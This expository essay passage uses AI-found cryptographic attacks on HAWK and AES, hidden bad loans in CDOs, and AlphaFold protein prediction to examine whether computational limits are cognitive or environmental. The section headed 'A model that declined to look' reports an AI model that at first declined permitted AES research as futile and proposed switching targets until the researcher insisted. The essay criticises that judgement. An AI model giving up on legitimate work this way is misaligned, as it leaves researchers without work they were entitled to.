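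In two dimensions this is easy. Repeatedly subtracting the shorter arrow from the longer reduces their squared lengths from 34 and 13 to 1 and 1 in four steps. HAWK's public key is a larger table of the same sort of numbers, and in HAWK-512 the grid has 1,024 dimensions. Simple subtraction doesn't work in that many dimensions, and the computation every known method needs grows exponentially with the dimension. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes the general idea as hiding a convenient lattice behind a random transformation that only the owner knows.

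HAWK went through two rounds of public review lasting more than two years. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* reports that the second round took 18 months and that HAWK was one of the nine candidates that advanced in May 2026. It was the only one based on lattices.

Experts had come close to breaking HAWK. In undated slides, Pulles, a mathematician in Amsterdam, wrote that it had "dodged two bullets", because details of its design protected it from two known attacks that worked on similar schemes. In 2024, another team broke one of the scheme's original assumptions, and the designers amended it. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the secret lattice could cut the problem to at most half its size. That would halve the scheme's strength in bits, but nobody knew of such a symmetry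 that an attacker could find.

Review also produced a false alarm when a 2026 paper claimed a polynomial-time attack on HAWK, based on four assumptions it described as plausible. Saarinen (2026), in *HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time*, implemented the attack, traced its failure at larger sizes to the fourth assumption, and concluded that HAWK was probably safe from the attack.

### The missing symmetry

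According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing piece of the attack on HAWK, the best-known example of AI cryptanalysis from July 2026. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. Their supervisor, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, mostly gave project management advice.

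The symmetry came from the structure that made HAWK efficient. To keep keys small, HAWK groups the coordinates of its lattice into polynomials. Replacing *x* with −*x* turns 3 + 2*x* + 5*x*² + *x*³ into 3 − 2*x* + 5*x*² − *x*³, and the result is the same whether this change is made before or after adding or multiplying polynomials. Earlier attacks on this type of problem had used a different symmetry. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that the sign change leads to the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles's theorem required. An attacker can find it by searching for a shortest arrow in a smaller lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. For HAWK-512, the hard part of the attack is a series of searches for shortest arrows in 257 dimensions.

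Most of these ingredients had already been published. Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, observed that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Researchers also knew where to look. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that NIST had asked them to examine this particular assumption more closely. It also describes a weaker attack, using a different method, that another researcher produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same month.

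Anthropic and its researchers gave these estimates of the cost of recovering a key:

| Size | Best attack before | New attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 8 × 10³¹ times |

The figures for the two larger sizes count elementary computer operations, while those for HAWK-256 use a coarser count, so the rows aren't directly comparable. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out that the technical paper's table starts from 2⁶² rather than 2⁶⁴ for HAWK-256. The article also says that the paper's figures for the larger sizes are upper limits, and that less cautious assumptions lower them to about 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁴⁷. Those would be close to the halving that van Gent and Pulles predicted.

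HAWK's designers published HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version, as a target. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program recovers one of its keys in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The old attack would have taken an estimated 7,000 to 28,000 years on the same server. Both sizes meant for real use remain impractical to attack.

HAWK passes the better-planner test for a cognitive limit because a better idea reduced the computation needed for an attack, while the public keys and the computers stayed the same. Yet in June 2026, a forger who knew every published method would have had no reason to treat the old estimates differently from a fact of nature. The forger could not have learned from the scheme itself that the estimate for HAWK-512 would soon fall by a factor of 2^42, or whether the remaining 2^108 would also fall.

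### A model that declined to look

The same Anthropic project included an attempt to attack the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 and which protects much of the world's data. The version with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds. Researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. The best attack on the seven-round version dated from 2013.

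At first the model would not work on the problem. One early run quoted by Anthropic ended with the message that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. Other messages suggested changing the target. The researcher replied, in several short and badly spelled prompts, that the goal was a hard and publishable result. About three days after starting on seven rounds, the model found a way to remove one stage in which the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. After further refinements, the attack ran 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

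Even so, an attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. Counting the amount of data as well as the running time, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* puts the improvement at only a factor of about 6.5 (2^2.7). It also calls the model's initial refusal the correct answer. That seems too generous, since the model was right that nothing easy remained but wrong to conclude that the search was pointless.

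That conclusion prevents its own correction, because a planner who is sure that a limit belongs to the world will expect a search to save nothing. Under Stigler's rule, such a search isn't worth doing, so the planner never starts one and finds no evidence that would change the estimate. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with HAWK. The first copy of the model to examine the key idea rejected it as infeasible, and the attack exists only because a second copy kept working on it.

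But a planner who never accepts such a judgment will waste a lot of time and money on hopeless problems. Pomerance lost his contest because he looked for a shortcut, even though one existed. The AES search cost about $100,000, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the result was correct. Anthropic also chose which results to publish, so we can't infer from the published successes how often such persistence works.

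The model's other results suggest that similar work can produce widely varying improvements. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed about 2⁸⁶ steps, and the model found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. For the ciphers and hash functions Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, it improved on earlier attacks by less than a factor of ten.

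Green gives a reason to expect some of this variation. Designers of ciphers such as AES can make them as messy as they like, so that an attacker finds little structure to exploit. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem that is hard for everyone except the key's owner, and such a problem requires orderly structure. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and Green thinks too few researchers have worked on them to rule out better attacks.

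### Faster only at enormous sizes

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an internal Claude model. The most prominent gives a quantum algorithm for problems related to two NIST standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. Like HAWK, both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, though they depend on different hard problems than HAWK does. The new algorithm exploits this structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that practical attacks had mostly ignored it.

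The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. For structured pieces of size *n*, its running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. If *n* doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent of a running time like 2ⁿ also doubles, while the new algorithm's exponent, when its running time is also written as a power of two, grows by only about a quarter (a factor of about 81/64).

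That describes how fast the required computation grows, but not how large it is to begin with. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), calls the scale of the attack "galactic". It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The older attacks are impractical too, but they need vastly less computation. The new attack's advantage also appears only as *n* grows, whereas both standards keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by using more pieces.

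So this piece of thinking gains an attacker nothing today at the sizes in use, but it did change what cryptographers expect. CIRG thinks improvements are likely soon but doesn't know whether they will reach practical sizes. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, whose theoretical foundations the other three papers strengthen. Three days after the papers appeared, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

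The model found no better attack on the mainstream unstructured schemes, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence that they are secure. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. Unless companies report the effort, nobody can tell a system that withstood a long search from one that nobody examined closely. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan argued similarly in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that only attempts by the strongest available attackers can make people trust cryptography more.

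### No known method and no possible method

When cryptographers call a problem hard, they usually mean that many capable people have looked for a fast method and published none. A proved lower bound is much stronger, because it also rules out fast methods that nobody has thought of yet. For example, five items have 120 possible orders. Six yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 cases, so no method that sorts by comparing pairs can always sort five items in six comparisons.

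A suitable lower bound for HAWK's problem or for factoring would turn a presumed environmental limit into a proved one, but no one has proved such a bound. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would concern the worst case, and a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key that people use. A bound also covers only the methods it describes. For example, the bound for sorting by comparisons doesn't apply to reading a number off each item and putting the item in the slot with that number.

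Many published lower bounds are conditional, which means they hold only if some unproved assumption is true. One popular assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999. It concerns puzzles in which one must set *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with *n*. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published disproofs that their models had found. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds and perhaps thousands of lower bounds had depended on the hypothesis. Anyone who had taken those bounds for facts about the world had been relying on a guess. However, the new methods are only slightly faster than exponential, and Brunner and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, which remains plausible,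 can support much the same kind of argument.

On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, a British official confirmed that a new and valid discovery exists but would not name the affected systems (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The head of the internet company Cloudflare told people to assume that it affects RSA and elliptic curves, another common basis for public-key systems. Until the details are public, most people who rely on RSA can't say how hard factoring, its underlying problem, is for the best-informed attacker.

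### Restoring the limit with longer keys

The defender can respond to a better attack by using larger keys, a change in the forger's environment that can offset what the forger gained through better reasoning. The attack on HAWK is still exponential, so larger keys would restore the old level of security. By the estimates above, HAWK-1024 after the attack, at 2¹⁸², is still harder to break than HAWK-512 was before it, at 2¹⁵⁰.

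HAWK could still be repaired, but the repair would reduce its main advantages, small size and speed. On July 29, a day after the attack became public, its designers withdrew it from NIST's process. According to The Hacker News, they said that doubling the parameters or moving to a more complex lattice would make HAWK uncompetitive with other schemes.

Longer keys work well against exponential attacks, because they add modestly to the defender's computation but multiply the attacker's. If designers lengthened keys by enlarging the structured pieces, the extra length would help far less against a practical version of the quasi-polynomial algorithm, since doubling *n* would add only about a quarter to the exponent. Cryptographers therefore take the lattice result seriously, even though the algorithm requires an absurd amount of computation. CIRG advises users to combine schemes that depend on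 different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly.

New keys also protect only what people sign or encrypt from then on. For a signature scheme this is often enough, since a forger usually has to act while others still accept the old key. But someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago already has all the data a future method would need to decrypt them, and can wait until one is found.

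## Bad loans hidden in financial derivatives

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows that a bank could hide bad loans in documents that anyone may read, much as HAWK hid its secret keys in public keys. The result concerns a simplified market and depends on an unproved assumption about computing.

### Lemons and pools

The economist George Akerlof described the lemons problem in 1970. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, but one car in five is a lemon, which looks fine and is worth nothing. Sellers know which kind they have and buyers don't, so a buyer will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars who want more than $800 withdraw. The remaining cars are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less, and trade may stop altogether. The owner of a good car will sell for $800 only if the car is worth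 at least $200 less to them than to the buyer, perhaps because they are about to move abroad. This $200 gap is the lemon cost of the market.

Banks face the same problem when they sell loans, because they know more about the borrowers than the buyers do. One remedy is a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security that pools many loans and uses the repayments to pay investors in a fixed order. In a shorter 2011 article with the same title, the Princeton team describes a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The buyer of the "senior tranche" receives the first $80 million of repayments, and the bank keeps the rest.

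Suppose the buyer believes that 10% of borrowers will default, while the bank knows that the rate is 15%. The expected value of the whole pool is $85 million, $5 million less than the buyer thinks. But the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If borrowers default independently, the higher rate lowers the tranche's expected value by only about $150,000, so its buyer has little need to know what the bank knows. In 2005 Peter DeMarzo proved a general version of this result, in which the lemon cost shrinks toward zero as the pool grows.

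In the 2008 crisis, many borrowers defaulted together, which made senior tranches far riskier than this calculation suggests. Arora and colleagues asked whether anything could still go wrong if buyers had the probabilities exactly right.

### How a seller sets the trap

DeMarzo considered a bank that puts all its loans into one CDO. A large bank sells many CDOs and has to decide which loans go into each. Arora and colleagues sort the loans into classes, such as mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. In the simplest version of their model, some classes are lemons, and every loan in them defaults. Every other loan defaults with probability one half. Buyers know these odds and roughly how many lemon classes to expect, but only the bank knows which classes they are. Each CDO takes its loans from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless too many of those loans default.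 The bank publishes the contents of every CDO.

CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on a Princeton technology policy center's blog, describes a seller who builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of loans. Each CDO holds 100 loans and fails to pay if more than 65 default. With no bad classes, or "lemons," the number of defaults per CDO averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so only about one of the 1,000 CDOs fails. If 50 classes are lemons and the seller spreads their loans at random, each CDO gets about five bad loans, and four or five CDOs fail.

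But the bank can make much more money by picking 100 of the CDOs and putting 30 bad loans in each. The average number of defaults in those CDOs rises to 65 (30 certain ones and half of the other 70), and about 45 of them fail. In total about 47 CDOs fail, ten times as many as under random pooling, although the loans are the same. If buyers pay the usual price, the bank keeps the amount they overpay.

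We can draw this market as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each class and each CDO is a point, and a link joins a class to a CDO if the CDO contains a loan from that class. The trap is a dense patch of the graph, with 3,000 links between the 50 lemon classes and the 100 chosen CDOs instead of the 500 or so that chance would produce.

Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost of such a set of products as E₀[*F*] − min E_L[*F*]. Here *F* is the total payout, E₀[*F*] is its average when there are no lemons, and E_L[*F*] is its average when *L* is the set of lemon classes. The minimum is over all sets *L* of the largest size the buyers think possible, so it is the average payout for the set that hurts them most. In the example, the trap costs the buyers about 46 payments, compared with about four if the lemons are spread at random.

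### Searching for the trap

A buyer could rule out a trap without knowing which classes are lemons, by checking that no set of 50 classes turns up suspiciously often in any group of 100 CDOs. Random pooling almost never produces such a cluster. But there are about 10⁸⁵ sets of 50 classes, far too many for any computer to check.

But as with the salesman's route, there may be a better method than checking everything. Two randomly filled CDOs share about 10 classes, while two of the trapped ones share about 23. A computer can compare all half a million pairs of CDOs almost instantly, so this particular trap would be easy to find.

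Traps can be harder to detect in larger CDOs. If each CDO holds 10,000 loans, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is only 50, and 300 bad loans do the same damage as 30 did before, but make up 3% of the CDO instead of 30%. If the seller also has many more lemon classes to draw on, the trapped CDOs overlap hardly more than the others. Arora and colleagues examined the known detection methods, such as comparing pairs and counting small loops of links, and found a range of sizes in which all of them fail. They then assumed that every other polynomial-time method fails there too. This is the planted dense subgraph assumption, under which no such method can do noticeably better than guessing at telling a random graph from one with a planted dense patch of this kind.

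If the assumption holds, the lemon cost depends on the buyer's computing power. Ordinary CDOs with tranches have payments that fall gradually as defaults mount. For these, suppose each class supplies 100 loans. Ignoring constant factors, the lemon cost is then about 1% of what the bad loans would cost someone who held them directly if the buyer has unlimited computing power, and about 10% if the buyer's computing power is limited. For the all-or-nothing CDOs in the example, a limited buyer's lemon cost can exceed the value of the bad loans, because one extra default can cancel a whole payment.

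### What distrust costs the bank

Buyers who know that they can't detect a trap will assume there is one, and the bank then suffers too. Arora and colleagues calculate this loss for a bank whose loans would be worth $100 million if none were bad (the amounts here are scaled to that figure). Buyers think that up to 20% of the classes may be lemons. This bank has 10%, so its loans are worth $90 million. It needs cash and values each dollar of expected repayments at 90 cents, so if buyers trusted it, selling everything would gain it $9 million. Since they don't, the bank has to show confidence in its loans by keeping a share of them, and the more the buyers fear, the larger the share. DeMarzo's formula gives these results:

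| What the bank sells | Share it can sell | Part of the $9 million it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 31% | $6.2 million |
| The senior tranche of one big CDO | 100% | $1.0 million |
| Many CDOs, to buyers with unlimited computing | 88% | $2.3 million |
| Many CDOs, to buyers with limited computing | 6% | $8.5 million |

So with limited buyers, packaging the loans into many CDOs is worse than not packaging them at all. Arora and colleagues chose the inputs to the last two rows as illustrations, supposing that unlimited buyers would expect a payout between $75 million and $76 million, and limited buyers one between $60 million and $80 million. The table therefore shows how the effect works but doesn't estimate its size in any real market.

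All of these losses would disappear if the bank could prove to buyers which classes were lemons, so by this calculation the list of lemons is worth $8.5 million when buyers are limited and $2.3 million when they are not. The unlimited buyers don't know which loans are bad either, but they can work out that the bad loans' location hardly matters. The value of information thus depends on how well the people who lack it can compute. For the limited buyers, being unable to search the graph has the same economic effect as the bank keeping the contents of its CDOs secret.

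Disclosure rules therefore don't solve this problem, although they do help against simpler kinds of concealment. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had picked especially bad mortgages for a derivative called Abacus, working with an investor who was betting against mortgages. Two banks that bought it without knowing this lost almost $1 billion within months. If someone had told them who chose the mortgages, they could have protected themselves without any calculation.

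Penalties for cheating may not work either. In the simplest version of the model, the trap becomes visible once the loans mature, because the lemon classes are those in which every loan defaulted. Arora and colleagues also consider a version in which default rates range from 50% to 80% in lemon classes and from 20% to 80% in good ones. Half of the good classes then look just like lemons, and it may still be infeasible to find the trap and prove in court that the bank set it. An honest bank would also struggle to prove that it set no trap, since nobody knows a short way to prove that a graph contains no dense patch.

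### How safe the assumption is

CITP's post called the search for a trap NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Boaz Barak, one of the four researchers, explained in a comment on the post that their assumption is about typical graphs rather than the worst case, and is stronger than P ≠ NP. Even in the worst case, nobody has shown that it is NP-hard to get within 0.1% of the densest patch of a given size, according to *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026). The problem is easy if the patch can be any size. *A Linear-Time Approximation Scheme for the Densest Subgraph Problem* (2026) gives an algorithm that gets as close as one likes to the densest patch in time proportional to the size of the graph.

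Researchers have studied a related problem, planted clique, for much longer. A clique is a group of points that are all linked to one another. In the planted clique problem, someone hides a clique in a graph whose other links were decided by coin tosses. Among a million points, chance produces no clique larger than about 40, so a search with unlimited time would detect a planted clique of 50. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) report in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* that after decades of work, no known polynomial-time method can detect cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of points, which is 1,000 in this example. They add that nobody has shown that if planted clique is hard, then finding dense patches in two-sided graphs, like those that link classes to CDOs, must be hard too.

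The main evidence in both cases is the failure of a large family of methods that add up counts of small patterns, such as links and triangles. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) uses this evidence to sort hidden patterns into three groups. Some are too faint for any test to detect, even with unlimited computing, and others show up in a simple count of links. An unlimited search would find the third group but no fast method can, provided that when pattern counting fails, all other fast methods fail too. That inference does not hold in general, since *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) gives counterexamples to one precise version of it. The planted dense subgraph assumption has not been refuted so far, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis had also survived until October 2026.

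It is also unclear whether the result applies to products of the size that banks sell. Keith Irwin, a reader of CITP's post, objected that the team had not worked out how long detection would take for existing CDOs, and Barak agreed that they had not studied these thoroughly. Barak added that people in the industry relied on simple simulations, which miss planted patches even where better methods would find them. Buyers at the time could probably have gained a good deal from better analysis before they reached the limit that Arora and colleagues describe.

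### A rule about how to pool the loans

Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposed that a contract or a regulator, rather than the seller, prescribe the graph of which positions belong to which derivative. The seller would decide only which asset fills each position, and buyers could easily check that the prescribed graph was used. Certifying that an arbitrary graph has no dense patch is very hard, but mathematicians know how to build graphs that provably have none.

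A simpler design than Zuckerman's shows why this works. It places 10,201 assets in a 101-by-101 grid and makes each straight line across the grid a derivative, with lines that leave one edge continuing from the opposite one. This gives 10,302 derivatives of 101 assets each, and every asset belongs to 102 of them. Two lines cross at most once, so two derivatives share at most one asset. A seller would therefore need at least 59 lemons to put 30 in each of two derivatives. A seller with 50 lemons can put 30 in only one derivative, while the bank in the earlier example did so in 100 derivatives with 50 lemon classes.

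Zuckerman uses expander graphs, in which any small group of assets is spread over almost as many derivatives as possible. Suppose each asset belongs to *d* derivatives, and for any group of up to ℓ lemons, at least *d* − Δ derivatives per lemon contain exactly one lemon from the group. Zuckerman proves that moving ℓ lemons can then change the total expected value of a tranche by at most Δ × ℓ × δ, where δ is the difference in expected value between a good asset and a lemon. With no restriction on the graph, the bound is *d* × ℓ × δ. For example, if *d* is 100 and Δ is 10, the most the seller can gain by moving the lemons is a tenth of the unrestricted bound. The proof allows for assets that all do badly in a recession.

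Random pooling would usually protect buyers too, if they could be sure it was random. A seller that generates the random numbers itself, for instance from the time of day, can try different times until the result suits it. Arora and colleagues mention that a trusted authority could supply the numbers, and one of CITP's readers suggested that buyers pick the loans themselves. A prescribed expander leaves no chance of an unfair pooling. In their slides for *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora and colleagues also sketch a payment formula that a seller could affect only by planting many more lemons, which would make the trap dense enough to find.

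Under Zuckerman's rule, buyers still bear the cost of lemons that an honest seller would have placed at random. The rule also works only if the number of lemons times the number of derivatives each belongs to is smaller than the total number of derivatives. The example with 1,000 CDOs is far from meeting this condition, since 50 × 100 is 5,000. Zuckerman also leaves open whether anything similar works for CDOs made of other CDOs, where Arora and colleagues found the largest gap between limited and unlimited buyers.

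### Is the buyer's limit still cognitive?

One could object that this case does not blur the line between cognitive and environmental limits. A buyer with unlimited cognitive ability would detect the hidden bad loans without any change to the market, so the limit is cognitive by the better-planner test. The prescribed graph only saves buyers a calculation, as the sorting buttons did for the shopper with four hundred laptops.

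The classification is correct for a buyer with unlimited computing power, but a pension fund can't become one. Even if it hires better analysts and buys faster computers, a seller with enough loans can still build traps it can't detect, provided the planted dense subgraph assumption is true. In that case, the limit remains for every real buyer until the rules of the market change, as an environmental limit would. The objection is stronger if the assumption is false, because a buyer who found a fast way to detect the traps could then avoid them without any new rule, just as a better idea weakened HAWK.

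The limit also depends on what other people decide. The seller creates it by how they arrange the loans, and a regulator can remove it by requiring a different arrangement. Zuckerman, rather than the buyers, worked out a suitable one. Under the assumption, buyers may gain almost nothing from spending an extra year searching the seller's graph, but they may gain a great deal if somebody spends that year designing the contract.

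## Predicting the shapes of proteins

HAWK's designers chose a lattice problem because it was hard, and a dishonest bank can choose a graph that is hard to search. Predicting the shapes of proteins looked like a similar problem for decades, although nobody designed proteins to be hard to predict. Biologists had data that implied the answer, but no computer could work it out. In 2020, a program called AlphaFold 2 solved much of the problem, using information that laboratories had collected for other reasons.

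A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is cheap, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) traces the question of prediction to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who held that each sequence adopts a specific structure. Anfinsen had unfolded a protein in a test tube and watched it regain its shape without help from a cell. If the sequence determines the shape, anyone who knows the sequence should in principle be able to calculate the shape.

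### Too many shapes to try

In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of the 99 links in a chain of 100 amino acids can be in three states, the chain has 3⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁷, possible arrangements. At ten trillion per second, trying them all would take more than 10²⁶ years, and the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. Yet many small proteins fold in thousandths of a second or less.

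Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, he thought neighboring amino acids quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest of the chain. Rose, in *Protein folding*, credits Robert Zwanzig and colleagues with showing that a suitably biased search removes the paradox. A bias helps for the same reason that feedback helps a thief open a combination lock. With 99 dials of three positions each, the thief may need 10⁴⁷ tries if the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, but at most 198 turns if each dial clicks when it is right. A folding protein gets feedback somewhere between these two extremes, because a good local arrangement usually lowers its energy a little.

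The other reason for pessimism came from computer science. In the hydrophobic-polar model, a protein is a chain of beads on a grid, and each bead either avoids water or doesn't. A folded chain scores a point for each pair of water-avoiding beads that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the example of a four-bead chain in which only the two end beads avoid water. This chain has 36 possible shapes on a flat grid, counting rotations and mirror images, and the 8 that bend it into a square each score a point. A chain of 21 beads has almost 900 million shapes.

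In *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998), Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a chain can reach a given score on a flat grid is NP-complete. A fast method for folding these chains could also be used to determine whether any given network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved a similar result for three dimensions in the same year. Finding the best shape is therefore NP-hard even in a model that leaves out nearly all the chemistry.

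### Why proteins might still be predictable

These results left open whether anyone could predict the shapes of the proteins that organisms use. Levinthal's count rules out blind search, but the speed of real folding shows that quicker ways exist. The proofs from 1998 concern the worst case, and the hardest chains may be nothing like natural proteins. A protein whose best shape was very hard to find would probably get stuck in other shapes, and a cell could not rely on it. Evolution has therefore favored sequences that fold quickly and reliably, though some need help from other proteins.

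Knowing that a short route exists doesn't reveal what it is. The obvious plan was to simulate the physics of how the atoms push and pull on one another. Such a simulation advances in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so following a protein for a thousandth of a second takes about a trillion steps. Simulations that track every atom first covered that much time in 2010. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists the computing needed as one obstacle to the physical approach. It also mentions that a protein's stability depends on its surroundings and that sufficiently accurate models of the forces are hard to produce, neither of which a faster computer would have fixed.

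Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that these methods improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016 and had little success on difficult proteins.

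### Evidence from related proteins

Researchers made progress by comparing the sequences of related proteins, which is information that plays no part in how a single protein folds. Many organisms carry versions of the same protein, with similar shapes but somewhat different sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one larger may do less harm when the other becomes smaller. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that amino acids in contact therefore tend to have correlated mutations. With enough related sequences, a biologist can look for positions that change together and infer which parts touch.

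A handful of relatives is not enough, because many positions will change together by chance. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions. Suppose each position holds one of two amino acids at random. With five sequences, about 300 unrelated pairs would seem to change together perfectly. With 20 sequences, there would almost certainly be none. Real relatives share ancestors, so their sequences are not independent, and a biologist needs more of them than this calculation suggests.

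AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in CASP in 2020, starts by searching databases for relatives of the protein. It arranges their sequences in a table with one row per relative and one column per position. A second table has an entry for every pair of positions and holds the network's current estimates of how they relate in space. The two tables then pass through 48 layers of processing that use each table to update the other. The updates also compare positions in threes, since distances have to be consistent. For example, if A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter.)

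The last part of the network turns the estimates into a shape. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point, then moves and rotates each one separately. At this stage it lets the chain break, so it can correct one region without moving the others. The program feeds the result back to the beginning and repeats the process, for four passes in total.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on laboratory structures released by April 2018. They then used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the laboratory structures. This improved accuracy considerably without any new experiments.

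In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. All entrants could use the same public archive of structures, and several teams used the largest of AlphaFold's sequence databases, so most of this gap probably came from AlphaFold's better network.

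The network still depended on the data. Its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 helped only a little. Jumper and colleagues also reran the CASP14 proteins without two databases that include sequences from soil, seawater and other environments. They scored the results using GDT, a scale from 0 to 100 that reflects how much of the protein lies close to its true position. Removing one database lowered the average score by 0.4 points and removing the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Either database could largely replace the other, unlike the two facts in Howard's bidding problem, which were worth more together than separately. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

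### Twenty billion dollars of structures

The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories have been filling since 1971. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, by the American group that helps run the archive, estimates that replacing its contents would cost more than $20 billion, assuming 200,000 structures at $100,000 each. Another RCSB PDB page gives a figure above $23 billion. The average cost is uncertain. Pacific Standard's *Protein Data Bank Deposits Are Life’s Building Blocks* gives $1 million to $2 million for complicated structures and a general range of $50,000 to $250,000. At that general range, the 230,000 structures now in the archive would cost between $11.5 billion and $57.5 billion. For the smaller archive that AlphaFold 2 learned from, the best guide is a 2017 estimate of $12 billion.

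By 2021 the archive covered about 100,000 different proteins. If each took one person only six months, the total would be 50,000 years of work.

Training the network was cheap by comparison. One full run used 128 processor cores for about 11 days, or 34,000 core-hours. Google then charged its customers about one dollar per core-hour, so a run would have cost about $34,000, a third of the average cost of a single structure. This excludes salaries and the designs that the team tried and abandoned, but even a thousand such runs would have cost far less than the archive.

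A laboratory that solved a protein's structure in 1990 usually wanted to understand that one protein, and valuing the structure by Howard's method would have meant counting only the decisions it could improve at the time. Thirty years later, the same structure helped train AlphaFold to predict millions of others. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. Decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

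### What is still hard in 2026

Structure predictions for single proteins have little room left to improve. The assessors of CASP16 (2024) found that entrants had not missed the overall fold of any target, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved (a domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit). In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) see barely any room for improvement in the backbone. In announcing the 2026 round, CASP (2026) described the 2024 results as a plateau and asked for targets in areas where current methods fail.

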